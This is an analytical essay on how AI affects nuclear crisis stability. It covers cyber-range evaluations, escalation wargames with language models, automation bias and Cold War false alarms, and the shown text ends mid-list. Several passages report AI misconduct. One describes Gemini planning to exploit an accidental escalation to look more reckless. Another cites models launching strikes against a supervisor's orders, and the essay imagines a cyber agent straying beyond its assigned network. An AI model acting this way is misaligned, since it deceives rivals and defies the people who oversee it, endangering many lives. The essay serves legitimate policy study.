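AI has very quickly become good at breaking into computer networks. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended test network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built a harder test, described in its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which simulates a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The task was to take over the administrator's account in the research part of the network.

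Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence about this one network. If the true success rate were below about 78%, a perfect score would have had less than a 5% chance. It is weaker evidence about any other network:

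- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The machines ran automatic protection software, but no security staff or defensive AI responded to the intrusion.
- One important Windows security feature was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- An error in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems from the start, although they had no passwords.

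Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. Some organisations may not have such a team. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes an exercise in which American government testers got into a water facility and a government organisation. The water facility quickly isolated them, while the government organisation failed to act on its security alerts.

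Tests on real software and hardware show large gains as well as limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class. A nuclear command network should be closer in difficulty to the Elite class than to an ordinary office network, though outsiders cannot check this.

AI is also helping defenders. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, which are packages of code that many programs share. Such proofs used to take experts years. Claude turned existing "fuzz tests", which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs, into mathematical statements that the program would not crash. It then wrote proofs that a separate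 program checked. In the process it found bugs, including one in an image decoder that ordinary tests had missed and that appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes.

These proofs apply only to the stated properties, inputs and assumptions, and so far only to fairly simple programs for one type of processor, as RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") explains. Somebody must first specify how the software should behave. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that even verified applications may behave unexpectedly in ways that let hackers in, because designers cannot anticipate everything users will do.

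An attacker needs only one route that the defender has failed to close, which favours attack while most of the world's software has not been proven correct. But defenders can work on their own code for years before a crisis, and a correct proof rules out a whole class of errors until somebody changes the program, so defence may well gain more in the end. Strategic systems could be among the last to benefit, because armed forces replace them slowly, or among the first, because governments can afford to verify a small amount of critical code.

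A state hit by a cyberattack, unlike one hit by a missile, may not know it has been attacked. Rendall and colleagues describe a state that enters a confrontation unaware that its rival has already compromised its systems, so both sides go to war expecting to win.

### What does the lack of testing add?

An attacker considering a nuclear first strike needs to know how often its AI will fail, as well as what it could do if it worked. Even very good software may not be reliable enough for such a strike.

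Suppose B has 100 launchers and A's AI-guided attack on each one succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others. On average 100(1 − *q*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survive is *q*¹⁰⁰. At a 90% success rate, 10 survive on average and the chance that none survive is about 1 in 38,000. At 99%, one survives on average and the chance that none survive is 37%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for how much A would have to gain from victory to make the gamble worthwhile. If π is the chance that the strike destroys B's whole arsenal, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of mounting the attack, a first strike pays only if victory is worth more than

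(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) ÷ π

The table leaves out *I* and sets π equal to *q*¹⁰⁰. Its last column gives the number of consecutive successful trials A would need to be 95% confident that the true rate was higher than the one shown.

| Success rate per launcher | Average survivors | Chance of none | Gain needed to justify a strike | Consecutive successes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | about 38,000 × *D* | 29 |
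| 99% | 1 | 37% | 1.7 × *D* | 299 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 0.1 × *D* | 2,995 |

At a 99% success rate, victory would have to be worth more to A than A would lose in nuclear retaliation for a strike to be worthwhile. The formula somewhat overstates the deterrent because it treats one surviving missile as doing as much damage as a hundred. Still, A needs a success rate well above 99% before a strike is likely to leave no surviving missiles, and establishing such a rate takes thousands of trials.

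A would struggle to run even 299 tests. It could test the software on its own launchers, but these do not use B's camouflage or roads. It could also track B's launchers in peacetime, but to check the software's accuracy it would have to know where the launchers really were.

### When one fault spoils every attack

The table assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently. This is doubtful with AI, because the same model may guide every weapon. If seven drones attacked one target and each had an independent 50% chance of hitting it, the chance of at least one hit would be 99%. But if the camouflage that fools one drone fools all of them, sending seven is no better than sending one.

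Correlation between failures changes the counterforce calculation even more. Attacks might still succeed 90% of the time, but with all failures sharing a single cause. For example, B might use a new decoy one day in ten, making every attack fail that day, while every attack on other days succeeds. An average of 10 launchers would still survive, but the chance that none survive would rise from 0.003% to 90%. A reckless government might find that tempting, though a cautious one would notice the 10% chance of facing all 100 missiles.

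Shared faults also make tests less informative. If A runs 299 successful trials against the same decoys in the same weekend's weather, it learns a great deal about how its system performs in those conditions. But it has tried only one set of conditions, and by the 3/*n* rule A can infer almost nothing about other conditions from one success. B can choose which conditions A faces in combat.

Shared faults endanger B as well. If B hides all its launchers by the same method, A needs only one breakthrough to find them. This is a good argument for keeping several kinds of nuclear force. If A had an even chance of eliminating each of three independent kinds, it would have only a one-in-eight chance of eliminating all three.

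### Does doubt restrain the attacker or frighten the defender?

An attacker should therefore be wary of its own untested AI. The RAND researcher Edward Geist has argued that states can use AI to deceive an enemy's sensors as well as to improve their own, and that an attacker who cannot trust what it sees may be easier to deter. By this reasoning, untested AI favours the defender, because a first strike must work almost perfectly, whereas the chance that a few weapons will survive is enough to deter one.

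The trouble is that the defender does not know how bad the attacker's AI is. Return to the costs used earlier, and suppose that a first strike costs A 20 if its AI works and 100 if it fails. A's engineers know how little they have tested and give it an even chance. The expected cost is 60, so A's threshold for striking is 60%, as it was before A had any AI. B knows only that A has deployed something, and cautiously assumes that it works 90% of the time. B then calculates the cost to A as

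0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28

and concludes that A will strike once it thinks an attack by B is more than 28% likely.

In a crisis, A might put that chance at 40%, and B might guess as much. A intends to wait because its system is too unreliable to make striking first attractive. But B fears the system and expects A to strike, so B's estimate of the chance of being attacked rises above 60%, which gives B a reason to strike first.

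Most governments with such a fear would strike first only as a last resort. They are more likely to disperse their forces or adopt launch on warning, which means firing before incoming missiles land. *Against racing to AGI* argues that AI able to locate nuclear forces would push states towards hair-trigger alert. Launch on warning protects a force from even a perfect counterforce attack, but it leaves the state much more exposed to false alarms. Dispersal is safer but can be misread. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* notes that launching the missile early to keep it from being destroyed could act as a deterrent signal and limit escalation, or could look like preparation for an attack.

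Russia's behaviour suggests that defenders do plan against what a system might become. In 2004 the United States began to field missile defences before it had finished testing them. Russia built Poseidon to counter these defences, even though they had performed poorly in tests. It may have had other reasons for building Poseidon, including prestige, and it responded over many years rather than in a crisis.

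Geist's argument and the fear of hair triggers can both be right, because they concern different decisions. Uncertainty makes a calculated first strike less attractive, but it also makes a frightened defender more likely to put its forces on a dangerous footing. More testing might help with missile warning, but it would not clearly help here. If the trials went badly, A would find it hard to convince B of this, since any government would say that its weapons were harmless. If they went well, A's threshold would fall from 60% towards 20%. Counterforce AI may be safest when neither side believes it works, but no state can bring that about alone.

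### Automated retaliation

A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike can also automate part of its retaliation. The Soviet Union did this with Perimeter, the "dead hand" mentioned earlier. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once officials switched it on, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was no link, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, so a launch still required a human to act.

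Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system, had a defensive purpose. It made an attack on the Soviet leadership less useful. It could also have made the leaders more patient, because they had less need to launch on a doubtful warning if they trusted that retaliation would follow their deaths. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a dead hand too. The system's weakness is that engineers could test the sensors and links separately but could never test the whole system in a real nuclear attack.

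Automation could also help an aggressor. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) consider a case in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. NATO might normally doubt the threat, because carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation. Russia could make the threat more believable by giving up some control to a machine programmed to launch despite that risk.

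They tested the idea in experiments on British Members of Parliament and two representative samples of the public. Participants read about the invasion and then about different kinds of Russian threat, assigned at random. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than ambiguous ones and made participants more willing to give in, with or without automation. All three experiments gave some evidence that automation also made threats more credible or more effective, but the 2025 paper calls that evidence "somewhat inconsistent". The 2026 article states the result more firmly.

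Automating the threat also had a drawback for Russia. Compared with an ambiguous threat, an automated one made the public see Russia as more dangerous and want more military spending. The public, but not the MPs, also thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely. However, reading about a threat in a survey is very different from deciding whether to defend an ally.

If the machine is undertested, its faults could weaken the threat. Suppose NATO values defying Russia at 10 and avoiding a nuclear war at 1,000. NATO should then back down if defiance raises the risk of war by more than 1 percentage point. If a reliable machine launches 5% of the time when NATO intervenes and never otherwise, NATO should back down. But if faults give the machine a 4.5% chance of launching even when NATO stays out, backing down reduces the risk by only half a point, and NATO does better to intervene.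 Coercion requires the victim to believe that obeying will keep it safe, and obeying cannot keep it safe from an erratic machine. Both sides would still face about a one in twenty chance of nuclear war.

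## How could a faulty AI system start or widen a war?

A single malfunction in a machine with authority to launch missiles could start a nuclear war, but most of the AI that states are putting into strategic systems has no such authority. It issues warnings, drafts assessments, steers vehicles or looks for ways into networks, so a fault has to get past people, other machines and usually another government before it leads to war.

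### A false warning with minutes to decide

Suppose State A has now put its missile-warning software into service without the last eighteen months of trials. A false alarm would have to pass through five steps to cause a launch.

| Step | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| The software mistakes a harmless heat source for an attack | Trials in rare conditions, or software that reports when an input is unlike its training data |
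| Another sensor seems to confirm the attack | Separate software, trained on separate data, for each sensor |
| Duty officers pass the warning on | Access to the raw signals, and knowledge of how the software fails |
| Advisers tell the president that B is attacking | Evidence about B's motives, or a call to B's leaders |
| The president orders a launch before the missiles would land | Forces that can survive an attack, so that the president can wait |

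The best reason to think such a war is unlikely is that all of these safeguards would have to fail. But a crisis weakens several of them at once. B then has a plausible motive to attack, so the political evidence no longer counts against the alarm, and B's leaders would deny an attack whether or not they had ordered one.

AI could give leaders more time to decide, as well as less. Pranay Vaddi, a former American official, told ChinaTalk that faster detection might give a president longer to make a prudent decision. If officers need eight minutes to assess a warning and software needs two, the president gains six. The president could use those minutes to wait for data from ground radars, which detect a missile later than satellites do. This benefit disappears if the military responds to faster assessment by planning to launch sooner.

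False warnings are most dangerous for states that have small or exposed arsenals, or that fear a rival's AI can find their submarines, because they have the most reason to worry that waiting would leave them unable to retaliate.

### An adviser that overstates hostility

An advisory system can do harm without raising an alarm. Suppose state B moves lorries near a missile base during a dispute with state A. A's software, which learned mostly from exercises in which the enemy attacked, labels the convoy as launch preparations. An analyst copies the label into a report, a language model summarises the report for the morning briefing, and another model uses the summary to draft options. A's president then reads that several sources point to an attack, when they all repeat the same label.

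Suppose A initially put the chance that B was about to attack at 10%, and that a report like this is three times as likely if B is preparing an attack as if it is not. One report should raise A's estimate to 25%. Three independent reports should raise it to 75%, above the 60% threshold for striking first in the earlier example. But if all three reports repeat the same label from the software, the estimate should still be 25%.

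Analysts could catch the mistake by tracing each report to its original source, or by asking colleagues who have not seen the label to interpret the convoy. They would probably have hours or days to do this, far longer than officers have to check a missile warning. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy institute memo, warns that corrupt or outdated data can pass through advisory software into decisions to use force while a human remains formally in control. The outdated database entry behind the Minab strike, as officials from the inquiry describe it, is a conventional example.

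### A drone or cyber agent that goes too far

State A's AI systems might act against state B in ways that nobody in A ordered. An underwater drone sent to follow one of B's missile submarines at a distance could lose contact with its operators, mistake a routine turn for an escape, and ram the submarine. An AI agent told to map B's air-defence computers could find a shared password and continue into the network that B uses for nuclear warning.

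Engineers can limit the damage. They can make a drone surface and stop when it loses contact, and they can confine a cyber agent with a separate program that blocks every address not on an approved list. But an enemy can disable such a drone by jamming its radio link, which is why armies in Ukraine want drones that carry on alone. An approved list works only if A's planners know how B's networks connect. Asking a person to approve each step would catch many errors, but the agent could then work only as fast as its supervisor.

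A leader's approval may also be too general to be a safeguard. Vaddi imagines a president, about thirty years from now, who approves one option for destroying an enemy's nuclear forces. Autonomous weapons already in the region then attack without further approval. He says that no American nuclear delivery system has this autonomy now. A commander who authorises a cyber operation today may face a milder version of the problem, because nobody can list in advance every computer that an AI agent will enter.

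### Would the victim believe it was an accident?

B can see that its submarine is damaged, but not that a software error caused the collision. A deliberate attack on its deterrent might look the same, and if B wrongly assumes the collision was an accident, it could lose the rest of its submarines. A will say it was an accident, but it would probably say the same after a deliberate attack.

Suppose an innocent A would call the collision an accident 95% of the time and a guilty A would do so 80% of the time. If B already thought an accident was 80% likely, A's statement raises B's estimate to only 83%. If B distrusts A and started at 50%, its estimate rises to 54%. A could send a more convincing costly signal, of the kind Kydd described, by recalling all its drones and handing over the software's records. If an innocent state would do this 60% of the time and a guilty one 5%, B's estimate would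 rise from 50% to 92%. But A's admirals would be very reluctant to withdraw the drones during a crisis.

A may not learn the cause in time either. Engineers could need weeks to work out why the software rammed a submarine, and until then A's leaders could not rule out that one of their own officers had changed its orders. Unfinished testing makes this worse because it leaves A with fewer records of similar faults to show anyone. A reputation for careless deployment might help A convince B that the ramming was a malfunction, but it would also give A a ready excuse for a deliberate attack.

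### When two automated systems react to each other

During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. A large automated sale had set off selling by high-speed trading programs, which then traded the same contracts back and forth. This could happen without any program malfunctioning. Prices in the main futures market steadied after the exchange paused trading for five seconds.

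The alert programs described earlier, each of which treats the other side's precautions as a sign of attack, could behave in a similar way. Imagine that A's software raises A's alert level by one step in error. B's software answers each step it sees with 0.8 of a step, and A's answers each of B's steps with 1.5. A's next rise is therefore

0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 steps

and the one after that is 1.44. The tenth is more than six steps. If A's software had instead answered each of B's steps with 0.6 of a step, the product would be 0.48, each rise would be smaller than the last, and the total would level off at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.48), or about 1.9 steps.

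Suppose states A and B each use software that raises its own state's alert level when the other's rises. Each software's response can be measured as the size of the rise it makes divided by the size of the rise it observes. Alerts will keep escalating if the product of the two responses is above 1, and neither state can calculate that product while the other's software is secret. B's software makes a smaller rise than the one it observes, so it would look cautious in any test that B ran on it alone.

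Limiting how far software can raise an alert without human approval would break the loop, as would a compulsory delay. Either would be hard to impose, because nobody can order both A and B to pause and each would fear being the only one to do so. A financial exchange, by contrast, can pause every trader at once and cancel bad trades afterwards.

Armed forces have an advantage over markets because they move more slowly. Loading bombers takes hours, and the crews doing it know that it is happening. A flash war therefore seems more likely between cyber defences, or between drones facing each other across a border, than between two nuclear commands.

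### What happens when language models run a nuclear crisis?

In most experiments on AI and escalation, a language model plays a national leader. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run eight invented nations. The models' moves included trade talks, cyberattacks, invasions and nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that all five models tested showed some escalation, and that arms races emerged even from a neutral start. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful moves were still more common than violent ones and that nuclear strikes were rare. The Rivera team's policy brief for Stanford's HAI institute adds that the most escalatory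 model was the only one not trained with human feedback. Such training may therefore encourage restraint, but the evidence is weak because only one model without it was tested.

Payne (2026), of King's College London, ran a longer and more elaborate game in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

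On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 actions to choose from:

- eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender
- a return to the positions held before the crisis
- eleven kinds of diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure
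- ten nuclear actions, from hinting at the use of nuclear weapons to destroying the enemy's capital

Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of the games. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets, in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Some models escalated further than others.

| Model | Games reaching the level of tactical use | Games reaching strategic threats | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
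|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the games without deadlines and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and the share of its games that reached the level of tactical nuclear use rose from 17% to 100%. Payne suspects that training with human feedback had made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance.

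Escalation also depended on which models were paired. In a scenario about keeping allies' confidence, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities, while two copies of GPT-5.2 went no further than nuclear hints in 40 turns. This fits the pattern of interacting alerts, where one system's behaviour is a poor guide to what a pair will do.

Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of becoming one that was one to three rungs higher on the escalation ladder, and only the side responsible knew that this was unintended. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but accidents turned two of its lesser actions, a campaign of battlefield nuclear strikes and a final warning, into all-out war. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, but this mostly reflects the simulation's settings. With about 13 nuclear-level actions in a game and a 10% chance of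 an accident in each, 75% of games would have at least one.

Some models tried to exploit their accidents instead of explaining them. Gemini, for example, wrote that an accident had probably made it look more reckless than it was, and planned to use that impression to hold its territory. A victim that expected this sort of behaviour would have good reason to doubt another state's claim to have acted by accident.

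### Did Payne's game invite escalation?

The game's rules largely rewarded escalation. On each turn, the state that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. The models received information about changes in territory, but not the numbers assigned to the actions. A concession would nearly always have lost ground, and no model ever made one. Another rule discounted threats of strategic attack until one side had used nuclear weapons, which made using them more rewarding.

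Some of the prompts also encouraged escalation. One scenario included the line "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction." Another mentioned the nuclear taboo but added that, with the nation facing annihilation, "all options must be considered."

Games with a deadline ended before the last move could have consequences. In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, wrote that there was no future turn in which to recover, and chose a limited nuclear strike. It won because the game stopped there, whereas a real president would have to face the retaliation. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, including the ones about a first strike and the fall of the regime, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of a more frightening scenario.

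The headline figure for nuclear use may also be somewhat high, because Payne's category for tactical use covers every action at or above a limited nuclear strike, including two that are only threats.

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, used a different design from Payne's and got very different results. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they let AI players write their own moves and set their own goals in a border dispute between nuclear-armed states. The players found ways out of the crisis, and did so again when one side was given extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and had changed more than one feature of Payne's design, so they don't claim to know which change mattered.

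One suspected reason that AI models escalate in wargames is the goals the game sets. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, put more weight on the text the models are trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are full of threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Leaders' private doubts rarely appear in the training data.

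### Do newer tests agree?

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in which launching always won. Only their side had nuclear weapons, retaliation was impossible, and the prompt said that the leadership expected a win. In one version, the model's side was certain to win even without launching. In that version, GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 of its English runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40% and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. The rules were identical, so the differences must come partly from the models' own tendencies.

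Those tendencies can change with the language or wording of the prompt, however. Sonnet's launch rate fell from 40% to zero when the prompt was in Japanese. In a follow-up, telling the model to reason in English raised the launch rate for the English prompt to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese held the rate to 37%. A ministry that tested its AI adviser with one wording could learn little about how it would behave with another.

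The largest test produced the least alarming results on nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked eight models about 151 situations written by international relations experts. They varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the stakes, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22%, depending on the model.

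All three experiments tested GPT-5.2. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in all of Payne's deadline games and launched in at least 93% of runs under every condition in Touchent's experiment, but it almost never recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' experiment. The same model can appear aggressive or fairly cautious, depending on what the experimenter asks it to do.

Inconsistency may be a bigger problem than aggression for a government that wants to use such a model. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. If a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five, an officer who asks once will probably not see it, while asking three times gives about an even chance of seeing it at least once. Staff could reduce this danger with little effort by repeating each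 question and reporting the spread of answers.

A model's advice also depends on which country it is advising. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of the answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this may reflect real differences in doctrine. But the same tendency might also lead a model to overstate North Korea's hostile intent if staff asked it to predict the country's next move. The benchmark did not test this, because it asked only for advice. By contrast, in an older test, CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, all eight models recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. A correction that works for one set of questions may therefore fail for another.

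More capable models are not necessarily safer. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, who examined 12 models newer than Rivera's. In that study, better reasoning did not remove the danger, and some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

### What can games show about real leaders?

Few studies compare AI models with human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 107 national security experts with teams simulated by AI models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by changes to the scenario. *Artificial Instinct* (National Security Institute, 2024) describes a Taiwan exercise from the same year in which the AI team produced long lists of recommendations, including plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid, while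 the human team concentrated on the issues it thought most pressing and made large decisions about those.

Panda and Reddie object to treating games between AI models as evidence about human crises. Such games produce data about the models, and people will probably still make the decisions in a real nuclear crisis. Payne accepts that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Human players in wargames do not feel that fear either, because no one dies when a game goes wrong. Players are also tempted to act because doing nothing is boring, whereas real leaders often put decisions off.

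Running more games cannot fix these problems. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a scale with a butcher's thumb on it, which gives the same wrong weight every time. Researchers would need to check the games against real decisions to use nuclear weapons in a crisis between nuclear powers, and there have been none. Expert judgement is a weaker substitute, because experts have no such decisions to compare the games with either. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), for example, describes a game about an Arctic conflict that tested whether an AI playing Russia would behave in ways experts recognised as realistic.

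A more useful experiment would keep people in charge and change the AI around them. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 whose players each had at least ten years of national security experience. The designers varied how much players knew about a rival's use of AI. State B faces a similar problem, though the players were not deciding for a real country.

### Do people trust the machine too much?

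Human control is a safeguard only if people are willing to overrule the software. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, makes them less willing, and there is some evidence of it in war. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* relays the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that generated lists of people to target in Gaza. They said that human checks took as little as 20 seconds and confirmed only that the target was male. Their accounts remain largely unverified.

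Researchers at West Point, the US Army's academy, wanted to know whether the pressure of battle would make soldiers trust faulty advice, according to Defense One (2026). In May 2025 they gave 236 cadets a hypothetical target-identification task, with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and compared the results with those of 702 members of the public in nine countries. Defense One reports that the academy's teaching on AI seemed to work, and that the cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI. But cadets who show in a survey that they understand AI may still defer to it when they are tired and working in a command centre.

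Another experiment, *Black Box Warfare*, published in July 2026 in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a close replica of targeting software and found the opposite of automation bias. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the abstract of what appears to be the same study. Participants were strongly averse to the algorithm, especially when an attack would cause heavy collateral damage. They became less averse, and weighed the advice more thoughtfully, when the recommendations came with explanations.

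The result is encouraging if it carries over to nuclear decisions. No attack would do more collateral damage than a nuclear one, so leaders might demand far better evidence before acting on a machine's warning. But aversion to the software can also be dangerous. An officer who distrusts it may pass on an alarm even when the software correctly reports that the alarm comes from a broken sensor. To judge when to trust the software, crews need to know how it tends to fail. State A gave up that knowledge, among other things, when it cut short its trials.

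Questioning an AI system's advice also takes time. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a Taiwan crisis workshop where organisers offered experts a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military options and predicted their consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it made its recommendations. In a crisis lasting days, such questions would slow decisions down, perhaps usefully, but a president with ten minutes to decide could not ask many of them.

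### Could AI make a crisis safer?

Better software could stop some false warnings at the start. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a program to remove false missile tracks by examining an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare a suspicious heat signal with those of known missiles, or recognise unusual readings from a failing sensor. A working fault detector would be particularly valuable because equipment failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. State A might benefit more from one if its sensors are older.

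A model can also help calm a crisis. In one of Payne's games, Claude received intelligence reports that its rival was about to launch a nuclear attack. Claude noted that the reports carried only moderate confidence and that acting on them might cause the war it was trying to prevent, so it opened by returning its forces to their original positions. Although it later escalated and won, its first response was the one most people would want from an adviser.

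*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) presents two simple measures that staff without technical training could use to control a model's tendency to escalate. Touchent's results suggest caution, because if a small change in instructions can make a model less likely to escalate, another may undo the effect.

Advocates of military AI can also point to a US Air Force test in the autumn of 2025 that compared AI tools from about half a dozen companies with American, Canadian and British military personnel on planning problems. The problems included planning an airstrike and protecting a drifting navy ship. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that at least one of the AI tools produced more plans than the humans, in less time and with fewer errors. Commanders who had good plans sooner might feel less pressure to choose a bad one.

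The Air Force could count those errors because an expert can identify the faults in a plan, such as sending an aircraft further than its fuel allows. An assessment of whether a rival is about to attack is much harder to check. If A's software warns of an attack by B, A raises its alert level and no attack comes, the warning may have been false, or the alert may have deterred B.

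## What happened when earlier strategic systems went into service before they were ready?

Cold War false alarms are easier to judge because investigators later traced many of them to a particular chip, tape or reflection. They can also help to test whether new technology is riskiest when it is first used. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes three workshops that RAND held in 2017 for specialists in AI and nuclear security. Participants agreed that the riskiest time would come just after AI made something new possible, such as tracking missile launchers or advising leaders on escalation. Errors and misunderstandings would be relatively likely in this "break-in period", and the risk would then fall as the technology improved and its users learned its limits. Each workshop had fewer than 20 participants, and their view was a judgement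 about the future rather than a finding from data.

A new system may well make more mistakes than an old one, but it is not necessarily more dangerous, because the yearly risk is the number of serious false alarms multiplied by the chance that each one leads to a launch. If a new system raises ten a year, and officers distrust it so much that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a launch, the yearly risk is about 1 in 1,000. Ten years later the system might raise only one a year, but if officers have come to believe it and the chance has risen to 1 in 500, the yearly risk has doubled. Testing the workshops' claim therefore requires knowing how readily people believed new systems, as well as how often those systems failed.

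### The Moon over Greenland

After Sputnik raised fears of a surprise Soviet attack, the United States built its first large missile-warning radars. On 5 October 1960, when the station at Thule in Greenland had been operating for only a few days, its radar detected the rising Moon and its computers reported a missile attack with near certainty.

A radar measures distance by timing an echo. An echo from a missile 4,000 kilometres away returns in less than 0.03 seconds, but one from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds. By then the radar has sent out many more pulses. The radar's software matched the Moon's echoes with these more recent pulses, so it calculated that the Moon was only a few thousand kilometres away.

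Officers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that warns of attack, doubted the alarm partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting. No missiles landed, and engineers changed the software to ignore echoes from the Moon. They had evidently not tested the finished system against a moonrise, which happens about once a day, so the fault was bound to appear almost at once.

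### Oko and the alarm of September 1983

The Soviet Union's first warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), had a fault that took much longer to cause a serious alarm. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, explains that they viewed American missile fields from the side, so that a rising missile's flame would show against black space, because they could not detect it against the Earth. Each satellite could watch for about six hours a day, so four would have been enough for constant cover. The designers allowed for nine, partly because sunlight, direct or reflected off clouds, might otherwise blind every satellite on watch at once. They had foreseen a problem similar to the one that later caused the alarm.

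Oko began limited operations in 1978 and went on combat duty in 1982, while engineers were still struggling with it. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 blew up this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. Podvig also mentions software problems but does not identify any test that the Soviets skipped. The programme also ran late, so Oko is a better example of a state relying on a system with known problems than of one racing to be first.

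On the night of 26 September 1983, Oko's computers reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that the duty crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. But the satellite's visual picture did not confirm a launch, and the officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false. An official commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

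In the popular version, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* credits his "gut feeling" and suggests that his decision may have saved the world. Podvig thinks Petrov acted well but calls the danger "somewhat exaggerated". The computer had probably already sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and several more things had to happen before a launch:

1. Officers at higher command centres, up to the General Staff, had to accept the alarm as real.
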